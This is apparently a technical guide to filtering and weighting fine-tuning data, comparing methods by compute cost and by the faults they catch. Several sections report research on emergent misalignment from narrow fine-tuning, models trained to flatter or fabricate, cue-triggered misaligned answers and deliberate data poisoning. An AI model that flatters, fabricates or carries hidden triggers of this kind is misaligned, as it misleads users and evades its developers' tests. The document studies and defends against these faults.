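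| Numbers from a biased teacher | Missed | Mostly missed | Unclear |

An activation score covers only traits the developer has a vector for, and computing it requires access to the model's internals. It measures how much an answer differs from the model's existing behavior, not how good the answer is, so a flattering answer scores near zero if the model already flatters as much.

Wang and colleagues offer separate evidence that activations can give early warning. They trained a second network to split GPT-4o's activations into many simpler features and found one, which they named "toxic persona", that drove much of the misalignment. This feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, while their behaviour tests still showed no misalignment.

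Language models that only read the data do much worse. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to predict whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would make a given fault more common. The models scored 0.48 to 0.65 on AUROC, the chance that a case where the fault increased gets a higher forecast than one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. A small statistical model reached 0.80 by combining an LLM's ratings of the data with how often each fault usually appears and how prone the model was to it before fine-tuning.

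Chen and colleagues then used these forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered data added the least misalignment for three of four models and tied for the least on the fourth. However, the results were mixed when the filter was compared with randomly deleting the same number of examples. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error. Developers can use such forecasts to choose which datasets to inspect more closely, but the forecasts aren't yet dependable as filters.

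### Asking for the fault during training

When the fault is spread thinly over useful examples, deleting them all would be wasteful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, instead keep the examples and add an instruction to the training prompt to produce the unwanted behaviour. They leave the instruction out when the model is in use. For a set of flattering answers, it might be "You always flatter the user."

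Tan and colleagues think this works because the line makes the behaviour less surprising. In terms of the gradient described earlier, the line leads the model to give the flattering tokens a higher probability p, so the pull 1 − p is weaker and there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. The line has to describe the fault, since a similar line that did not mention it had no such effect.

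In one test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish examples included the line "You always speak in Spanish." Without that line, the trained model answered in French. In another test, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated broad misalignment from three narrow datasets, one of them insecure code. But the models trained on insecure code still wrote it, with or without the line, so wrong answers need repair or removal even when inoculation is used. Inoculation can also weaken useful behavior. GPT-4.1 trained on Spanish answers in capital letters learned to use capitals less reliably when the added line told it to speak Spanish.

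Later work shows that the behaviour often returns. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models against the Hitler answers with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The inoculation failed in one model, while seven gave Hitler's name in at most 1 per cent of replies when there was no system prompt. When the training line was restored, the nine successful models gave the name almost every time, compared with 31 per cent without inoculation. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

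*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour the closer its activations are to those of the line used in training. Similarity in activations predicted this effect better than similarity in wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies a similar idea before SFT. In that study, every cue resembling the training prompt raised misalignment, and even negated versions often did.

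Training on the model's own answers helps somewhat. When GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers it had written itself under the inoculation line, that line later produced misaligned answers about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when another model had written the training answers. Inoculation is therefore safest where the developer controls the system prompt, because a customer who writes their own may restore the behaviour by accident.

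### Steering during training

Preventative steering serves the same purpose by adding the persona vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Because the vector already produces the trait, training shifts the model's weights less towards it. The developer removes the vector after training.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models trained to flatter or fabricate. Without steering, the models showed the trained trait in 89 to 100 per cent of cases. The table gives the rate that remained at the strongest steering setting, and how often harmful requests succeeded on HarmBench, a safety test, without and with steering.

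| Model and trait | Trait remaining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, flattery | 27.9% | 8% → 12% |
| Qwen 7B, flattery | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen 14B, flattery | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Llama 8B, fabrication | 94.6% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen 7B, fabrication | 77.3% | 72% → 4% |
| Qwen 14B, fabrication | 70.0% | 91% → 6% |

Steering removed only part of the trait, and in the fabrication runs it changed refusals far more than fabrication. The change in refusals was mostly an improvement, perhaps because the fabricated answers had weakened the models' refusals. But the safety tests gave conflicting results. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to flatter, HarmBench showed no change, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42 to 59 per cent. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points, so a developer who checked only general ability would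 have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single run.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) rewrote 5 per cent of the data to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model traits such as overconfidence and avoiding conflict. They compared four ways to reduce these traits: steering, inoculation, filtering, and subtracting a penalty for the trait from the reward. All four worked, but removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread across a whole answer. They applied the methods mainly in preference training, so the ranking may differ for SFT.

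### Testing the trained model

Neither the filters nor these remedies can guarantee a clean result, so the developer has to test the trained model's behaviour as well as its data. The behaviour tests can also reveal deliberate poisoning, though an attacker may choose a cue that no tester would think of.

The first requirement is a control model, trained with the same settings on data from another source, to show how much change is normal. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences drift even when the training data carries no bias, and that the most common preferences drift most.

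The test prompts should include two groups:

- ordinary requests unrelated to the data, including some in which the user is wrong or asks for something harmful;
- the same requests with cues from the data, such as each source's format, subject and system prompt, along with any inoculation line and its opposite.

Detecting a rare fault requires testing many answers. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat examples, it gave misaligned answers to prompts with a coding cue 0.41 per cent of the time. A test of 100 answers would miss this fault about two-thirds of the time, while a test of 800 would miss it about 4 per cent of the time.

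The developer can also look for changes in the model before training ends. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measures average activations along seven trait directions at every checkpoint. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a test prompt before fine-tuning partly predict how badly it will answer that prompt afterwards, which could help the developer choose what to test most.

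If a test finds broad misalignment, a little more training may suppress it. Wang and colleagues reduced it to 0.1 per cent with 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5 per cent with 120 examples of good health advice. But they tested without coding cues, and the 0.41 per cent above remained after far more corrective training. After any corrective training, the developer should therefore repeat the tests that include cues, and trace any cue that still triggers misalignment to its source in the pool.

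## Costs, and when to combine the methods

Few developers can afford every method described so far, and what they spend on scoring examples is unavailable for training, auditing or testing. Compute is the easiest cost to estimate.

### Counting compute

A model with N parameters performs about 2N operations for each token it reads, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. This forward pass is enough to produce a loss or a reward score. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, so a training step takes about 6N operations per token. Ivison and colleagues base their estimates on these figures. A more detailed count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) was 12 to 20 per cent higher for Llama 2 models.

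Suppose a pool has T tokens and a developer trains for E passes. Training on everything takes 6NTE operations. A reward model with R parameters scores the pool once for 2RT, and training on the kept fraction k then takes 6NkTE. The filter repays its compute within one run if

2RT + 6NkTE < 6NTE.

Dividing by 6NTE gives

k < 1 − R / (3NE).

| Reward model | Trained model | Passes | Filtering saves compute if k is below |
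|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8B | 1 | 67% |
| 8B | 8B | 2 | 83% |
| 0.6B | 8B | 2 | 98.8% |
| 8B | 70B | 2 | 98.1% |
| 70B | 8B | 1 or 2 | never |
| 70B | 8B | 3 | 2.8% |

Scoring with a 70-billion-parameter reward model can still save compute over several training runs, because the scores do not depend on the model being trained and can be reused. With k = 80 per cent and two passes, the total savings from training an 8-billion-parameter model would exceed the compute used for scoring on the eighth run over the same pool.

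The k in this formula is a share of tokens, not of examples. In the earlier example of length bias, a single ranking kept 80 per cent of the examples but 89 per cent of the answer tokens. With models of equal size and two passes, that filter would use more compute than it saved. An LLM judge that writes out its reasons uses even more, since every token it writes also needs a forward pass.

### What the scoring compute could have bought

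A filter may be a poor use of compute even if it uses less than training on the full pool. Scoring the pool with a reward model as large as the trained model takes as much compute as one training pass over a third of the pool. The developer could instead use that compute to train on more random examples.

This matters most when the filter keeps very little. Choosing 10,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million with a model of equal size takes nearly 100 times as much compute as training on them for two passes. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+, their similarity method, was not worth its extra compute compared with balanced random selection until it chose about 326,000 examples. At that size, it came within 0.1 points of training on the whole pool while using 22 per cent of the compute, by the formula above. Their own estimate counts the compute for scoring the pool twice, which would raise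 the figure to 39 per cent.

The scorer can also be small. Ivison and colleagues varied the model that computed the similarities. Eight models trained on the selections of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 61.9, compared with 63.0 for the selections of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Two 70-billion-parameter scorers did no better than Llama 2. Similarity is probably easier to judge than quality, so using a small reward model may hurt results more.

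Yin and Rush studied total compute on a larger scale. They fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on subsets of a 96-million-token pool, targeting three benchmarks. The table compares the compute each selection method uses with the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model once on the whole pool.

| Method | What it measures | Selection cost |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words shared with examples of the target task | almost 0% |
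| Small embedding model | Similarity of meaning | 1% |
| Perplexity, 7B model | Loss | 34% |
| LESS, 7B model | Gradient agreement | 184% |

Yin and Rush found that, with the same number of training examples, LESS, a gradient-based method, usually gave the best model. When they also counted the compute used for selection, BM25 and the embedding model did better for trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and LESS did as well only when a 7-billion-parameter model selected data for a 70-billion-parameter model. Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model must be about 5 times as large as the selecting model for perplexity to be worth its compute, and about 10 times as large for gradients.

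Those ratios are a poor guide to reward-model filters, because none of the four methods measures whether an answer is good. The ratios also come from training for a single pass, and with more passes selection would take a smaller share of the total compute. The theory behind them assumes that no subset can beat the full pool, so selection can only save compute, whereas a quality filter is meant to remove examples that make the model worse.

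*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* summarizes earlier studies as showing that no selection method consistently beats the others, or even random selection, across different compute budgets. The method that performs best in a small trial may therefore not be the best at full scale.

### Compute during training

Loss truncation needs no reward model, but it saves little compute. An example's loss must be computed before the example can be skipped, so skipping avoids only the backward pass, which takes 4N of the 6N operations per token. Skipping c = 10 per cent of examples therefore saves at most 6.7 per cent of training compute. If the warm-up, during which nothing is skipped, takes half of the first of two epochs, the maximum saving falls to 5 per cent.

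The implementation can eliminate even that saving. Setting the skipped losses to zero saves no computation if the software still runs the backward pass on the whole batch. If the software first scores the batch, discards the intermediate results and then runs the kept examples again, it uses 2N + 0.9 × 6N = 7.4N operations per token, 23 per cent more than ordinary training.

TailSFT takes one forward pass over the pool with the base model, then skips more of each batch. If it skips half, two training passes take 10N operations per token instead of 12N. DFT adds almost no computation, because its weights are probabilities the model has already computed. A method that compares the loss with a reference model's loss needs one forward pass with the reference model, plus the computation to train that model.

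### The compute and memory that gradients need

Gradient methods need a lot of memory as well as compute. The full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model on one example has 8 billion numbers, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Most methods therefore use LoRA, whose added weights are about 1 per cent of the model, and compress the gradients further with a random projection.

LESS is slow. Yin and Rush list 6 hours for its warm-up and 48 hours for computing gradients on a single A100 GPU, with 17.7 gigabytes of stored results. Selection then takes less than a minute, so most of the computation can be reused for several tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model and MMLU as the target, LESS beat the less compute-intensive methods at equal compute only when this computation was spread over 20 tasks. Ivison and colleagues did not run it on their 5.8 million examples because it required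 too much compute.

Using more hardware can make a run faster but more expensive. Liang and colleagues cut the time for a complete LESS run on 100,000 examples from 8.4 hours on one GPU to 3.6 hours on eight, a 57 per cent reduction that used 3.4 times as many GPU-hours.

For methods that select examples at every step, the reported overhead depends on the comparison. Wang and colleagues measured 6.47 seconds for one step of Filter-then-Weight, which trains on a quarter of the candidates, and 5.75 seconds for four steps of ordinary training, which cover all of them. Filter-then-Weight therefore takes 12 per cent longer to process the same number of candidates, but about 4.5 times as long for each example it trains on. By the second measure, Online LESS takes 2.9 times as long as ordinary training, and GRAD-MATCH 8.4 times.

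Long conversations make the memory problem worse. A common way to compute gradient agreement without storing full gradients needs memory that grows with the square of the text's length. In a test by Wang and colleagues with eight training examples of 8,192 tokens each, this method used 25.8 gigabytes. At 16,384 tokens, it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Reordering the calculation cut its memory use at 8,192 tokens to 76 megabytes. The rest of training then limited the text length. With standard software, the 1-billion-parameter model ran out of memory at 4,096 tokens, and a memory-saving version of the loss calculation extended this to 16,384.

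### Labour and repeated runs

For a small project, people's time may cost more than all the scoring. If labelling one example takes three minutes, a 400-example audit takes 20 hours, and having a second person label 100 of them adds five. Checking factual claims could double that. Building a trusted set of a few hundred examples, with two people checking every answer, takes at least as long again.

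Ivison and colleagues report that training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about half an hour on one H100, and training on 2.5 million took 62 hours on eight. At those rates, one training run on a pool of 100,000 examples would take between 5 and 20 GPU-hours. Computing the similarity vectors for 4.8 million examples took 87 GPU-hours.

Testing usually takes far more compute than scoring. The comparison recommended earlier requires training on the full pool, the filtered set, a random subset and a matched random subset. With k = 80 per cent, this takes as much compute as 3.4 runs on the full pool. Using four seeds for each raises the total to 13.6 runs, and using the 14 seeds needed to detect a one-point difference raises it to about 48. Scoring with a model of equal size takes a sixth of the compute of one full-pool run, so filtering saves only 3 per cent on the first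 run and 20 per cent on each later one. At that rate, it would take nearly 70 runs to save the compute used by even the four-seed comparison, so for most teams filtering at this k makes sense only if it produces a better model.

Changing the model also makes some results out of date. Reward scores and audit labels remain valid as long as the pool stays the same. Losses, gradient scores and activation scores are specific to one model, so the developer has to compute them again for a new one. A reward filter's cutoff also has to be set again if the developer chose it by trial runs, because a stronger model may gain less from the weaker examples.

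### Truncation after a filter

Combining two methods makes sense if each finds faults that the other misses. A reward filter followed by loss truncation is an obvious candidate, because the filter scores the answer's quality and loss truncation measures how well the answer fits what the model has learned.

In the invented pool, the reward filter with k = 80 per cent left 80,000 examples, of which 4.9 per cent were bad. Suppose the developer then applies truncation with c = 10 per cent, and truncation catches the same share of each kind of bad example as it did on the unfiltered pool.

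| Kind of example | Left by the filter | Skipped | Still trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad: broken text | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Bad: fluent but unhelpful | 600 | 120 | 480 |
| Bad: factually wrong | 2,100 | 630 | 1,470 |
| Bad: flattering | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Good | 76,100 | 6,935 | 69,165 |
| All | 80,000 | 8,000 | 72,000 |

On the filtered data, truncation skips 1,065 bad examples and 6,935 good ones. Its precision falls from 42.5 per cent on the unfiltered pool to 13.3 per cent, mainly because the filter has already removed most of the broken text. The share of bad examples in training drops by only one percentage point, to 3.9 per cent.

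Truncation could skip most of the hard good examples. If the filter removed hard and easy good examples at the same rate, 7,610 hard ones are left. If all the good examples that truncation skips are hard, the model misses 91 per cent of those 7,610 in that pass. The assumed catch rates may also be too high, since a bad answer that got past a reward model is probably more fluent than average and has a lower loss.

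So c, the share of highest-loss examples skipped, should be smaller after a good filter. A perfect ranking would remove the 1,065 remaining bad examples by skipping 1.3 per cent of the filtered pool, so 1 or 2 per cent is a more reasonable starting value than 10. The 400 audit labels are too few to check this value, because only 320 of those examples survive the filter and the top 2 per cent of them is six examples. The developer should label about a hundred of the highest-loss examples in the filtered pool and set c to zero if few of them are bad.

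A second method helps more when its errors are more independent of the filter's. If the developer follows the filter with gradient agreement instead, at the rates assumed earlier, the share of bad examples falls from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent. Skills that the trusted set does not cover still lose half their weight, so this combination depends on a broad trusted set.

### Adjusting a reward score by the loss

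Some methods combine the two signals instead of applying them in turn. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) uses them to choose which language model should write the training answers. It finds that larger models are not always better teachers, and suggests that some teachers' answers suit the trained model better than others'. Its compatibility-adjusted reward is the average reward score of a teacher's answers, lowered according to the base model's loss on them, with β controlling the size of the penalty.

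Neither reward nor loss is enough on its own to choose a teacher. Suppose teacher A's answers have an average reward of 2.0 and a loss of 1.2, and teacher B's have a reward of 1.8 and a loss of 0.6. Reward alone favours A, but a score that combines the two favours B if β, the weight on loss, is large enough. Loss alone would favour a teacher that gives simple, poor answers to every question, because such answers are easy to predict.

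This score is better for choosing between whole datasets than between single examples. The loss, averaged over thousands of answers to the same instructions, gives some information about a teacher's style. For a single example, the loss also reflects difficulty, so a filter based on the adjusted score would penalise the correct but improbable answers that a model most needs to learn. A developer who plans to repair answers can use the score to compare two or three possible teachers on a sample.

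### Filtering as a form of reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT (2025) starts from a connection between filtering and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of answers the model itself writes, while SFT raises the probability of answers from another source (*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2025).

Let q be the distribution of answers in the pool, and let the reward r be 1 for an answer that the filter keeps and 0 for one that it drops. The average reward of the model's own answers is J(θ). We can rewrite it as an average over the pool's answers by correcting for how much more or less often the model would write each one:

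J(θ) = E_q[r × p_θ / q].

For any positive number z, z ≥ 1 + log z. Putting z = p_θ / q gives

J(θ) ≥ E_q[r × log p_θ] + a constant.

Maximising the right-hand side is ordinary SFT on the kept examples. Filtering and then fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the reward that reinforcement learning would maximise directly. The bound is exact when the model matches the pool and loosens as they diverge. At z = 2 the bound uses 1.69 in place of 2, and at z = 5 it uses 2.61 in place of 5.

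Importance-weighted SFT is meant to tighten the limit. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the method as multiplying each token's loss by the ratio of the current model's probability for that token to a reference model's, and keeping this weight within a set range. Suppose the range is 0.2 to 1.8. A token with a probability of 0.4 under the reference model and 0.6 under the current model gets a weight of 1.5. If the current probability is 0.02 instead, the ratio is 0.05, so the weight is raised to 0.2. Like DFT's weights, these reinforce what the model is already learning, but the range limits the feedback.

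The filter supplies all the information about quality here. If a flattering answer passes the filter, it receives a reward of 1, and its weight grows as the model learns to flatter.

Wu and colleagues, who developed the rival DFT, tested the method on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On answers that had passed a reward check, it averaged 31.9 per cent across five benchmarks, against 30.3 per cent for ordinary SFT on the same answers. On ordinary worked solutions, without this check, it did worse than SFT for some combinations of model and benchmark. These results fit the theory, which requires a reward to separate good answers from bad ones, but a 1.6-point gain in a competitor's experiment is weak evidence. Unlike DFT, the method also requires extra computation to obtain the reference model's probabilities.

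### PoFT and a direct test of combination

Fan, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, take their quality signal from chat models that other developers have already trained. Their method, PoFT, trains a model to give each answer a higher probability than those chat models do. If ℓ is the trained model's average loss per token and ℓ_ref is the mean of the chat models' losses, its objective is

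L = −log σ(ℓ_ref − ℓ).

The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient for the example multiplied by

w = σ(ℓ − ℓ_ref).

The quantity inside the brackets is the RHO-LOSS score described earlier, with finished chat models as the reference. PoFT converts this score into a weight between 0 and 1 instead of using it to rank examples. In the earlier table, the hard example scored 1.8, which gives it a weight of 0.86. The garbled text and the already-learned example both scored 0.1, which gives them a weight of 0.52. PoFT therefore emphasizes learnable examples without removing the garbled ones. The weights also reflect the chat models' biases. If those models predict flattery more easily than the trained model does, flattering answers get extra weight.

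Fan and colleagues compared filtering alone, weighting alone and both together. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 240,000 examples from OpenHermes and averaged its scores on six benchmarks. Each filter removed 20 per cent of the data. The filters were IFD, InsTag (which counts the topics and intentions in an instruction), the automatic scorer DEITA, and the chat models' average log-probability.

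| Filter | Ordinary SFT | PoFT | Gain from PoFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.94 | 63.52 | 1.58 |
| Chat models' log-probability | 62.14 | 64.69 | 2.55 |
| IFD | 64.71 | 64.95 | 0.24 |
| InsTag | 64.04 | 64.27 | 0.23 |
| DEITA | 64.31 | 64.49 | 0.18 |

PoFT alone gained 1.6 points, and the three established filters alone gained 2.1 to 2.8. After one of those filters, PoFT added only about 0.2 points, so most of its benefit had disappeared, although Fan and colleagues conclude that the methods combine well. Truncation similarly loses most of its value in the invented pool once a filter has run.

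The second row is the exception, because PoFT gained more after this filter than without it. The two use the same chat models, so we would expect them to overlap most. There is no obvious reason for the result, and it may be chance. Each cell in the table is a single score taken after the last pass, and ordinary SFT scores on this dataset had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across passes. The table also has no comparison with a random 80 per cent of the pool. IFD did best of the four filters here but did worse than random selection in Ivison and colleagues' tests, so part of the filters' gain may depend on the pool or the benchmarks.

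PoFT's advantage over ordinary SFT grew when Fan and colleagues added 50,000 examples with mismatched answers and typing errors. They also tried replacing the OpenHermes answers with new ones from the chat models that PoFT uses for weighting. Ordinary SFT on the new answers scored 60.2 to 63.2, depending on which model wrote them, so weighting the original answers worked at least as well as rewriting them all. Computing the weights with three chat models of 6 to 8 billion parameters increases the compute of a two-pass run by about half.

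Liang and colleagues tested offline selection and online weights on the same examples but did not combine them. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 72 per cent on MMLU with either selection by similarity or weights based on loss, compared with 69.5 with random selection. On competition mathematics, it scored 64.4 with selection by similarity, 59.6 with weights based on loss and 58.8 with random selection. In the Filter-then-Weight experiments, described earlier, adding weights to selected examples helped in some versions and hurt in others.

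Testing whether two methods complement each other takes four sets of runs: neither method, each alone, and both. Measuring how much one method changes the other's effect takes twice as many runs per set as measuring a simple difference. With the noise that Xia and colleagues observed, an effect of one point requires 27 runs per set. Deciding whether to add a second method to a filter already in place takes fewer runs, because the developer only has to compare the filter alone with the two combined.

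### Comparing the methods

The table below gives a judgement for each kind of fault, based on the evidence in earlier sections. It lists extra compute as a share of an ordinary two-pass run on the whole pool. These figures apply when any scoring model is as large as the trained one, and they exclude the compute saved by dropping examples before training.

| Method | Broken text | Unhelpful | False | Flattering | Extra compute | What it needs |
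|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Most | Few | None | Few | Almost none | A check of what each rule removes |
| Reward-model filter | Most | Most | Some | Few, may favour them | 17% | Audit labels to set k |
| Tests, answer keys or retrieval | Some | Some | Many, where a check exists | None | Varies widely | Reliable tests or sources |
| Loss truncation | Most | Few | Some | Very few | Saves up to 7% | A warm-up and a log of skipped examples |
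| PriFT | Weakened | Little effect | Weakened, with new facts | Little effect | 17% | A model that already knows the subject |
| TailSFT | Kept | Uncertain | Often kept | Uncertain | Saves 17% if it skips half | Clean data |
| Gap to a reference model | Some | Some | Only on subjects it knows | Only if it flatters less | 17%, plus its training | Checked data to train the reference |
| PoFT, three chat models | Weakened slightly | Some weakened | Uncertain | May favour them | 50% | Chat models without the fault |
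| Gradient agreement (LESS) | Many | Many | Few | Many, if the trusted set covers them | 150% or more | A trusted set and much memory |
| Activation scores | Unreliable | Unreliable | None | Many, if the model flatters less | At least 33% | A vector for each trait |
| Inoculation | No effect | No effect | No effect | Weakened | Almost none | A known fault and control of the system prompt |

No method in the table reliably finds false claims without outside information, and only two are likely to find most of the flattering answers. A team mainly worried about either fault gains little from adding another general quality score.

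### An order of work for a small team

Take a team with one or two people, a pool of about 100,000 examples and an 8-billion-parameter model.

1. Label 400 examples, with some from every source. If one source holds most of the bad ones, repair it, replace it or use less of it before doing anything else.
2. Remove broken text, duplicates and benchmark leaks with simple rules, and read a few dozen of the examples that each rule removes.
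3. Score the rest with a small public reward model. Set k from the audit labels, probably between 85 and 95 per cent, and check what the filter does to answer length, hard prompts and the mix of tasks.
4. Train on the filtered set and on a matched random subset with the ordinary loss, using three or four seeds each. If the filtered set does not win, keep the rules and drop the filter.
5. Label a hundred of the highest-loss examples that remain. Try truncation at 1 or 2 per cent only if many of them are bad.
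6. Test the finished model for flattery, false claims and the cues in its training data.

At the training times above, the runs in step 4 take about 25 to 150 GPU-hours. The team can probably leave out gradient methods, PoFT and activation scores. The setup time would be better spent on a larger audit or on repairing the worst source.

### An order of work for a large team

A team that trains many models on pools of millions of examples can spread the cost of scoring across those models, so stronger scorers are worthwhile.

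1. Audit every source and repeat the audit whenever one changes. Build a trusted set at the same time, with separate checked sets for choosing settings and for the final test.
2. Apply the rules, then run the checks that need outside information: unit tests for code, answer keys for mathematics and retrieval for factual claims. Send hard prompts with failed answers for repair instead of deleting them.
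3. Score every remaining answer with a strong reward model and store the scores. Choose k separately for each source and difficulty level.
4. Compare the filtered set with matched random subsets on a tenth of the pool, then confirm the result at full scale with fewer seeds.
5. Add one online method at a time to the filtered pool and keep it only if it beats ordinary SFT there. Gradient agreement is a reasonable candidate if flattery remains common, and TailSFT if reinforcement learning comes next and the data is clean.
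6. Screen the sources with activation scores for traits that matter, and run behaviour tests with and without cues from the data.
7. When the base model changes, reuse the labels and reward scores, but repeat the trials that set k and recompute anything that depends on the model's losses or gradients.
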